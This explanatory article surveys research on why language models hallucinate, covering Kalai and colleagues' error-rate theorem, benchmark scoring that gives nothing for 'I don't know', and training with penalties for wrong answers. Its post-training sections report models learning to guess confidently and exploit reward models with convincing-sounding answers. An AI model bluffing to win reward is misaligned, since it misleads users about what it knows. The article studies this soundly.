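They then imagine a separate test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples come from the training distribution and are labeled "valid". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The test-taker has to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test without further training by classifying a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong.

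The theorem links the two rates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction term, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The birthday question has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.005. A true/false question has as many wrong answers as right ones, so the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

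The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. The scaling argument above is the reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cut-off.

Above the cut-off, the rule classifies everything as valid, so its only mistakes are the errors there. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally common, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates each error above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test. Above the cut-off, the model's error rate is therefore at least twice the misclassification rate.

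Below the cut-off, the rule classifies every text as an error, so its only mistakes there are valid texts. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the training distribution below the cut-off. By the definition of δ, the share of the model's output below the cut-off can be smaller than this by at most δ. Valid texts below the cut-off make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything else the model generates there is an error. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

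For the honest model in the birthday example, the cut-off is 1/364, or 0.27%. Each date has a probability of 0.22%, so the rule classifies them all as errors, including the right one. The right date makes up 40% of the test (80% of the valid half), so the misclassification rate is 40%. The model is perfectly calibrated in the required sense, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.8 − 0.005, or 79.5%, compared with the actual rate of 79.8%.

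The other two models show how δ affects the bound. For the model that always abstains, δ is 0.8, because "I don't know" makes up all of its replies but only 20% of those in the training text. This cancels the first term, so the theorem permits an error rate of zero. For the model that commits to 3 July, δ is 0.9 if that date is wrong. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 10%, although nearly every reply is false. The bound is a minimum, so a badly calibrated model's error rate can be far above it.

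A model can fail the Is-It-Valid test for reasons other than missing facts, and the theorem covers those too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in a similar way. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

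### Facts seen only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the misclassification rate depends on how many of them are missing from the model's training data. Researchers can't count the missing facts directly, but they can estimate the number from the facts that do appear.

Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices drawn at random from a much larger supply, and 200 of them are about people mentioned only once in the pile. The chance that the next notice is about somebody new is then about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It works because rare items that have appeared once are very similar to rare items that have not appeared yet. If a person accounts for a fraction q of all notices, the chance of seeing them exactly once in N notices is Nq(1 − q)^(N−1), so on average they add q(1 − q)^(N−1) to the share of notices about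 people mentioned only once. The chance that they are missing from the pile and appear in the next notice is q(1 − q)^N, which is nearly the same when q is small.

Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that are one-offs the singleton rate, leaving out any example that answers "I don't know". Their theorem for arbitrary facts gives, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

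where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The corrections can matter. With a billion examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the floor is about 19%. With a million it falls to about 8%, because the third term is then 0.12.

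The proof holds even if a model remembers every fact it saw once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday it has seen and still makes errors at close to the singleton rate. All its errors are about people whose birthdays it never saw. For these people, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random, like the honest model in the table. The number of birthdays that appear once matters only because it indicates how many such people there are.

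The central step in the proof is that the training data contain no information about an unseen person's birthday, so the birthday can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. The Is-It-Valid rule then does no better than chance on that person, and doubling a misclassification rate of one half gives the full share of unseen facts.

This explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Each capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. But more text does not necessarily help with obscure facts. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the theorem without questions or abstentions, point out that in many large collections, the fraction of items that appear only once stays steady as the collection grows.

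### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They call a fact that appears once a "monofact." PNAS published the study in February 2026.

Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were lists of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists and then generated 10,000 of its own. By changing how unevenly the facts repeated, they varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose with it, roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, and miscalibration is subtracted from the theorem's lower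 bound on the hallucination rate.

They also fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name and six details such as a birth date, home town and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when it was lower.

Miao and Kearns changed calibration without changing the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the small T5 model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing particular facts stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have improved it slightly. With GPT-2, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%.

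The experiments support the theorem's basic idea that one-off facts increase hallucination, and that a model can reduce it somewhat by becoming less calibrated. They are weaker evidence about a modern model's pretraining. A bigram model cannot remember a whole list, so it will combine one film's director with another film's year even when both facts were in its training data, and some of its errors must come from that weakness. T5 and GPT-2 are small by current standards, and they were trained on the test facts during fine-tuning. PNAS also lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem.

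### What rarity leaves unexplained

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, although the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that it is unavoidable in general. A program that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be very bad at predicting text, so its δ would be large.

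Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the framework of Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem to show that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate. Their proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

That assumption works for birthdays, but in science some untested ideas are much more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop it for a group of plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make one discovery for every hallucination, on average. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training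 sets with more one-off facts led to more correct proposals on test items from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. The models' tendency to go beyond their training text produced both the discoveries and the errors.

Invented references are harder for the theorem to explain. Kalai and Vempala argue that most publications appear many times in the training data, since even an uncited paper tends to be listed on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, so there is no statistical need for models to make them up. Yet *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for citations and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model.

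Repetition matters for references, but one or two appearances are apparently not enough. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's computer science references were more accurate for papers with more citations, and that the model reproduced references almost word for word above about 1,000 citations. The instructions gave the model no way to abstain. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, but the errors seem to come more from poor memory than from facts the model never saw.

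Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain how limited memory could cause hallucination. They consider a model that must give a confidence score to any plausible claim but has a limited number of bits to store a list of the true ones. They assume perfect training data and count every claim outside that list as false. They prove that when true claims are rare, the model gets the lowest log loss by giving the same high confidence to every true claim and some false ones. Ruling out those false claims would take more memory than the reduction in loss justifies. They saw the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

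A model in this position assigns probabilities that do not separate the false claim from the true ones, so it is not guessing in the way the honest birthday model was. It is more like a student who misremembers than one who picks an answer at random.

Other evidence suggests that rarity is a poor predictor of hallucination in some fields. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could supply the standard code for a medical concept. How common the concept was had almost no relation to how often the models made up a code (correlation −0.04). However, the study measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a condition that doctors mention every day may have a code that rarely appears online.

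### Errors without an exam

A pretrained model gives a false birthday because a date usually comes next in text of that kind, just as someone asked to write a realistic obituary for a stranger would include a date of birth. The answer resembles a student's guess because it is specific and the model lacks the knowledge to support it, but no marking scheme made the guess worthwhile.

Alexander is right that training raises the probability of a surname such as Smith after "my friend Mr." whenever Smith turns out to be the next word, but his account needs correcting because training also penalizes wrong guesses. Any probability that the model puts on Smith has to come from other surnames, so its loss is higher whenever the next word is Patel. Over many examples, the probability of Smith settles near its real frequency. Always answering Smith would therefore do very badly in pretraining, although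 it would be an excellent policy on an exam that gives wrong answers zero marks rather than a penalty.

In the abstract of the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluations both "reward unwarranted guessing". Their theorem supports a weaker claim, which they make elsewhere in the paper, that pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards errors. Pretraining penalises a model that abstains more often than the writers of its training text did, so in a loose sense it favours answering. But it also penalises a model that assigns all its probability to one answer. If models learn to prefer a confident guess to a spread of probabilities that reflects their uncertainty, they must learn it after pretraining, when developers begin to score whole answers.

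## Does scoring after pretraining teach models to guess?

Most tests that developers use to score whole answers apply zero marking. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a test-taker who wants the highest expected score should never abstain, however little they know.

The proof starts with a question that has a finite list of plausible replies, including some abstentions. The examiner's answer key scores each reply 1 or 0. Abstentions always get 0, and at least one other reply gets 1. The test-taker hasn't seen the key but has beliefs about which keys are likely. Since every possible key gives 1 to at least one reply, the replies' chances of getting 1 add up to at least 1. At least one reply must therefore have some chance of earning the mark, while an abstention has none.

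If a question has no right answer, every reply scores 0 and abstaining ties with guessing. A test-taker who thinks there might be an answer still gains by guessing. But the proof only identifies the policy that earns the most marks, and test-takers may follow another one. The applicants in Uruguay left blanks on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, even though the proof applies equally to them.

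### What the leaderboards reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed four leaderboards that were influential in mid-2025 to see how often benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on its own benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks used across the four leaderboards give no credit for that answer.

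Two of the nine benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without a "don't know" option. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real software problems, and a failed patch gets the same score as an admission that the model could not find the fault. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. A model has little opportunity to invent facts on this test, so IFEval's scoring matters less to the argument.

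Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, publishes a calibration error next to each model's accuracy, but accuracy is the main score. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that calibration error would work as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, takes its questions from real conversations with users, and a language model grades the replies on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so a partly invented answer could score higher. This is an inference from the instructions, and a reply that explained what was missing might score better than a bare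 "I don't know".

Language models also grade several other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. A bluff can then earn full marks, as it occasionally does on a written exam.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. HELM alone has hundreds, and some of them reward abstention. In one, a test for social bias, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But that test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not the one HELM features first.

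*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) also finds zero marking in four older benchmarks, including MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. An audit estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. A model can earn a mark by reproducing a mistake in the answer key but gets nothing for declining to answer.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to two small OpenAI models from 2025, without stating how they would mark the answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on only 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%.

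Under zero marking, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points. With a penalty of L for each error, the two models tie when

20.6 − 76.8L = 16.0 − 20.8L,

which gives a penalty of about 0.082. Anything higher puts GPT-5-mini ahead. That is a third of the deduction on the old SAT.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, marks per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini, marks per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
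| 0.082 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

The two models tie at such a small penalty because so few of o4-mini's extra answers were right. For every 100 questions, it answered about 61 more than GPT-5-mini, getting 4.6 more right and 56 more wrong. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Although these are different models, greater knowledge seems unlikely to explain any of o4-mini's lead, because GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher when both were instructed to guess.

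### Choosing models by score

Scoring a model on a benchmark doesn't change the model. Scoring can teach models to guess only if something like the score influences what developers build. This could happen when developers choose between versions of a model, when human raters judge its answers, or when a program rewards correct answers during training.

Kalai and colleagues' paper mostly describes the first of these, and its evidence is that companies report benchmark scores. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on several of the same tests. Companies clearly care about these scores, but that doesn't establish that they have rejected cautious models because of them, since outsiders never see the versions a company discards.

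In an experiment in the *Nature* paper, researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The table gives approximate results for the runs with no instruction about marking.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
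| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions. Most users would probably accept that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because this safeguard can replace an answer with an abstention but never a wrong answer with a right one. The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost, but it doesn't show whether any developer has rejected a safeguard because of a loss like that.

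The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggest that at least one developer has accepted lower accuracy from a model that abstains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test and abstained on most of the questions. Its other scores may have made up for that, but selection by accuracy evidently did not prevent its release.

### Answers that sound right

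Much of post-training has no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, discussed how such scoring affects truthfulness in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder reported that he began with an earlier step, in which a model learns to imitate written examples and its answers aren't scored. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model already has that fact from pretraining, it learns to answer questions correctly. If it doesn't, it learns to give a film title that its knowledge doesn't support.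 The people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts the model has, so even accurate examples can teach it to make things up.

Examples can also teach a model how to express doubt, but Schulman thought they could not teach it when to do so. He saw reinforcement learning as the solution because a model seems to have some information about whether it can correctly answer a simple question, and rewards could teach it to use that information. So in his account, scoring whole answers could stop a model from guessing if the scores are good enough.

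Schulman did not think OpenAI's scoring was good enough yet. Its reward model predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much, so its scores could not reflect how much worse a confident error is than a clumsy hedge. Raters also lacked the information to check many claims. Training therefore relied on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right".

A rater who cannot spot an error rewards guessing more than an exam that gives zero for wrong answers, because a plausible falsehood gets full marks and may beat a true answer that admits some doubt. Deducting marks for wrong answers would not help, because the rater does not know which answers are wrong. Lambert's lectures on the method list "verbose, confident-sounding answers" among the signs that a model has learned to exploit its reward model.

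OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training affects confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After post-training, the match was much worse. Post-training combined several methods, including reinforcement learning, so the comparison could not show which of them caused the change.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version also trained on written examples were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because the two earlier stages use the logarithmic loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and the preference stage does not. The result is weaker evidence about human raters, because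 the preferences used to train this model came from GPT-4.

Miscalibration is also different from hallucination. A model that assigns a wrong date a 30% probability and one that assigns it 95% may both state that date to a user. The overconfident model will repeat the error more consistently, and a safeguard that flags low-confidence answers will be less likely to catch it.

### Rewarding right answers

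When questions have an answer key, developers don't need raters. A model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to train models that reason before answering, mainly on mathematics and programming. The reward usually follows zero marking. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala blames post-training too, saying that it penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors.

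Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, giving one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is one-eighth if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The right answer is seven-eighths above average, so training makes it more likely. The other attempts are each one-eighth below average, so training makes "I don't know" less likely, along with the wrong answers.

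If all eight attempts score 0, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This would nearly always happen with a stranger's birthday, because eight blind guesses include the right date only about 2% of the time. So this training could hardly teach a model to invent birthdays by rewarding invented ones. The habit would have to carry over from questions where guesses succeed more often.

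Two studies that Ravikumar discusses suggest that such habits can carry over. Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention on 20 datasets and found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found that training models only on school mathematics problems made them more likely to call on software tools, such as a search engine, that were not available. Ravikumar's explanation is that the training rewarded always producing a number, and that the models went on producing something when they should have declined.

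Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they prompted a model to reason, without any further training. The reward cannot explain that part of the result, and reasoning itself may make a model more likely to fill gaps.

Ravikumar also warns against treating benchmark scores and training rewards as the same thing. Changing a leaderboard's scoring affects which models developers choose to release. It affects training directly only if developers also train on the benchmark's questions.

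### Paying for honest confidence

If right/wrong rewards teach models to guess, changing only the reward should make models guess less. Experiments that do this are the closest thing to a causal test.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the reward for right answers and added a penalty for misplaced confidence. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text, but in two-thirds of cases the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs that contained the answer. One copy earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence q and received a Brier penalty, so a right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one lost q². Neither scheme gave credit for leaving a question blank.

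Under the second scheme, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right scores p² on average. This rises with p, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, a model could sometimes score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If it had a 50% chance of being right and reported that honestly, it would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0.

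The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on HotpotQA and six tests not used in the training.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: right | Other tests: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
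| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The copy with the right/wrong reward got almost the same results as a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, for instance, it was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it elsewhere. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

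But the model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the right/wrong reward did not create the problem. On HotpotQA, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy even narrowed, because accuracy rose. On the other tests, the reward widened the gap but did not increase the number of wrong answers.

The Brier copy still answered wrongly about as often as the other copy (37.9% compared with 37.0% on HotpotQA), but its confidence labels gave readers a better warning. A wrong answer labelled "10% confident" arguably isn't a hallucination, though a user who ignored the label would be just as misled.

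Training on mathematics gave similar results, with a calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26. In one variant, the researchers first trained the model on 500 worked examples that included discussions of uncertainty. The model became very well calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply. They suspect that the examples made it forget some of what it had learned.

### Training with a blank allowed

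In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) made training more like a negatively marked exam by letting the model abstain. For a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one scored −t, and "I don't know" scored 0. This is ordinary negative marking scaled down, so the break-even point is the same.

Their early experiments compared this reward with zero marking. They trained three open models each way, then scored all of them under negative marking with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. A model that always abstained would score zero.

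| Model | Questions | Average score after zero marking | Average score after negative marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | TriviaQA | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | NQ-Open | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-Open | −0.35 | −0.04 |

In all six comparisons, the model trained with negative marking scored higher than the one trained without it. The test also used negative marking, which gave these models an advantage, but the result is still what the exam analogy predicts. Models trained without a penalty did badly once wrong answers lost marks. However, only one of the models trained with negative marking scored higher than it would have by never answering.

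The main study examined Qwen3-14B more closely, training it on 504 questions with four variations of the negatively marked reward. Before training, with the threshold stated in the prompt, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. After training, it answered between 28% and 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those answers wrong. The best-scoring variation reduced wrong answers per hundred questions from about 34 to 6, but it also reduced right answers from about 45 to 22.

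The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, so a sensible candidate would give up some right answers by leaving out anything close to a coin toss. But even the best variation scored only 0.009 above zero. The researchers also built a separate filter that learned to accept or reject the original model's answers. It accepted 31 answers per hundred questions, and only 14.5% of those were wrong. So the trained model was abstaining on many questions it could have answered safely, and still answering others it should have left blank. On NQ-Open, all four variations scored below zero.

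These figures overstate the errors somewhat. The grading program counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed answer, and a review of 150 replies found that the program had rejected 40 correct ones.

The size of the penalty also had little effect on how often the trained models abstained, although training had made them abstain more overall. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that they answered fell by about two percentage points. It fell by about as much in a model whose training reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

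### Why the size of the penalty disappeared

Later in October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation for similar failures in earlier work. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

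Suppose a model tries a question eight times, answering wrongly six times and abstaining twice. With a penalty of 1 mark for each error, the abstentions score 0.75 above the average and the errors 0.25 below it. With a penalty of 9, these gaps grow to 6.75 and 2.25. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 above and 0.58 below in both cases, so the model receives the same training signal with either penalty.

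The penalty's size affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Terven and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, but they describe a related problem. If every attempt in a group is an answer, raising their threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. A model that never abstains during training therefore gets no direct evidence that abstaining would earn a higher reward. *UCPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also traces overconfidence to the way such training compares attempts, and proposes treating confident and uncertain attempts separately.

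He and colleagues removed the division. This made large penalties count for more, but it also made training unstable, because a threshold of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9 and a few such questions could outweigh the rest. They therefore scaled down all the rewards for questions with high thresholds, gradually at first and more strongly as training went on. Scaling the rewards for right answers and errors by the same factor doesn't change the threshold.

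They trained two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, each with a stated threshold between 0 and 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, the smaller model abstained on about 19% of questions when the threshold was 0.1 and on about 49% when it was 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with zero marking, with a fixed penalty, or with the earlier method of varying penalties hardly changed with the threshold.

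The models lost little knowledge from this training. When required to answer every question, the smaller model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a copy trained with zero marking. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. So a model can learn to abstain when errors are penalized without losing its ability to answer when they aren't.

The smaller model's 81% is still below the 90% required by the highest threshold, and the shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model answered only 8.3% of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. Training more than halved its losses there, raising its average score from −0.309 with zero marking to −0.132. But its shortfall from the requested accuracy barely changed, from 0.372 to 0.368, which implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right.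 The model had learned to answer fewer of these questions but had not become much better at choosing which ones to answer.

### From small models to chatbots

All of these experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. They show that rewards can make a model guess more or less, which is the main claim about post-training that the exam comparison depends on, but they don't show that the rewards used for commercial chatbots made those chatbots guess more. Qwen3-14B already answered most TriviaQA questions before Terven and colleagues trained it, and negative marking would reduce guessing whether the habit came from earlier rewards, from imitating written examples or from pretraining.

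A stronger test would train copies of one pretrained model with zero marking, with negative marking and without reinforcement learning, then count the false answers each copy gave to ordinary users' questions. Terven and colleagues compared zero marking with negative marking, but on trivia. Damani and colleagues included a copy without reinforcement learning, but none of their copies earned anything for a blank.

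Commercial training may already penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Negative marking on exams gives the same order, although the specification does not set the size of the penalty. GPT-5-mini also declined to answer nearly two-thirds of SimpleQA questions without any instruction to be careful, which suggests that something in its training had taught it to abstain.

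Scoring is one of several possible causes of the hallucinations that remain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources: scoring, flaws in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and theoretical limits on what any program can compute or learn. When a chatbot gives the wrong birthday, more than one of these could be responsible, and we can't tell from any of the experiments above how much scoring contributed.

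## Do models guess less when told that errors cost marks?

A student who reads that wrong answers on an exam lose marks can change tactics without further teaching. In Baldiga's experiment, people left questions blank only when errors lost marks.

The training experiments described so far changed the models. A more direct test of the comparison is to state the marking scheme in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. If models guess for the same reasons as students, they should abstain more as the penalty for errors rises, and answer every question when errors carry no penalty and a blank earns nothing.

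If a model guesses just as often when told that errors cost marks, scoring may still have taught it to guess, because the habit may be too strong for an instruction to change. But the model would then be more like a student who guesses out of habit, whatever the marking rules, than one who works out whether a guess is likely to gain marks.

Being willing to abstain is not enough either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that a model can follow such a rule only if it treats abstention as an available reply, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold.

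### Four leading models and a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no marking scheme stated and then with open rubrics for thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 marks per error.

The rubric was a short note after the question. In Moon's reprint, the version for a threshold of 0.75 begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The version for a penalty of zero begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." The rubric gave the models the threshold, which a student whose paper lists only the marks would have to work out. In a small test, Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty instead and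 got similar results.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table shows their average marks per question under negative marking, first when they were not told the rule and then when the prompt stated it. The "not told" figures for penalties of 3 and 9 are calculated from each model's right and wrong answers without a rubric.

| Model | Penalty 1: not told → told | Penalty 3: not told → told | Penalty 9: not told → told |
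| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.46 | −0.13 → −0.05 | −1.8 → −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.18 | −0.83 → −0.31 | −3.5 → −1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.22 | −0.92 → −0.17 | −3.7 → −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.53 → −0.20 | −2.3 → −1.0 |

Stating the rule helped every model at every penalty. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

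The scores also limit how many errors the models could have made. With a penalty of 9, GPT-5's score of −1.34 requires at least 15 wrong answers per hundred questions. If it got no more questions right than when told to guess (about 50%), it gave at most about 20 wrong answers. Without a rubric it gave 44 per hundred, so it cut its errors by more than half, but it still lost more marks for the remaining errors than it earned for right answers. Gemini 3 Pro changed less. It gave 28 wrong answers per hundred without a rubric and, by the same calculation, between 17 and 25 with a penalty of 9.

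Kalai and colleagues call the negative scores overconfidence, but the scores alone can't establish that. A model would also score below zero if it assigned low confidence to its answers but gave the penalty too little weight.

### Told to guess

GPT-5-mini changed even more, in the opposite direction. It abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when given no rule, but on 1.5% when the rubric told it to guess. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. The older o4-mini got 20.2% right with the rubric, so telling both models about the zero marking was enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

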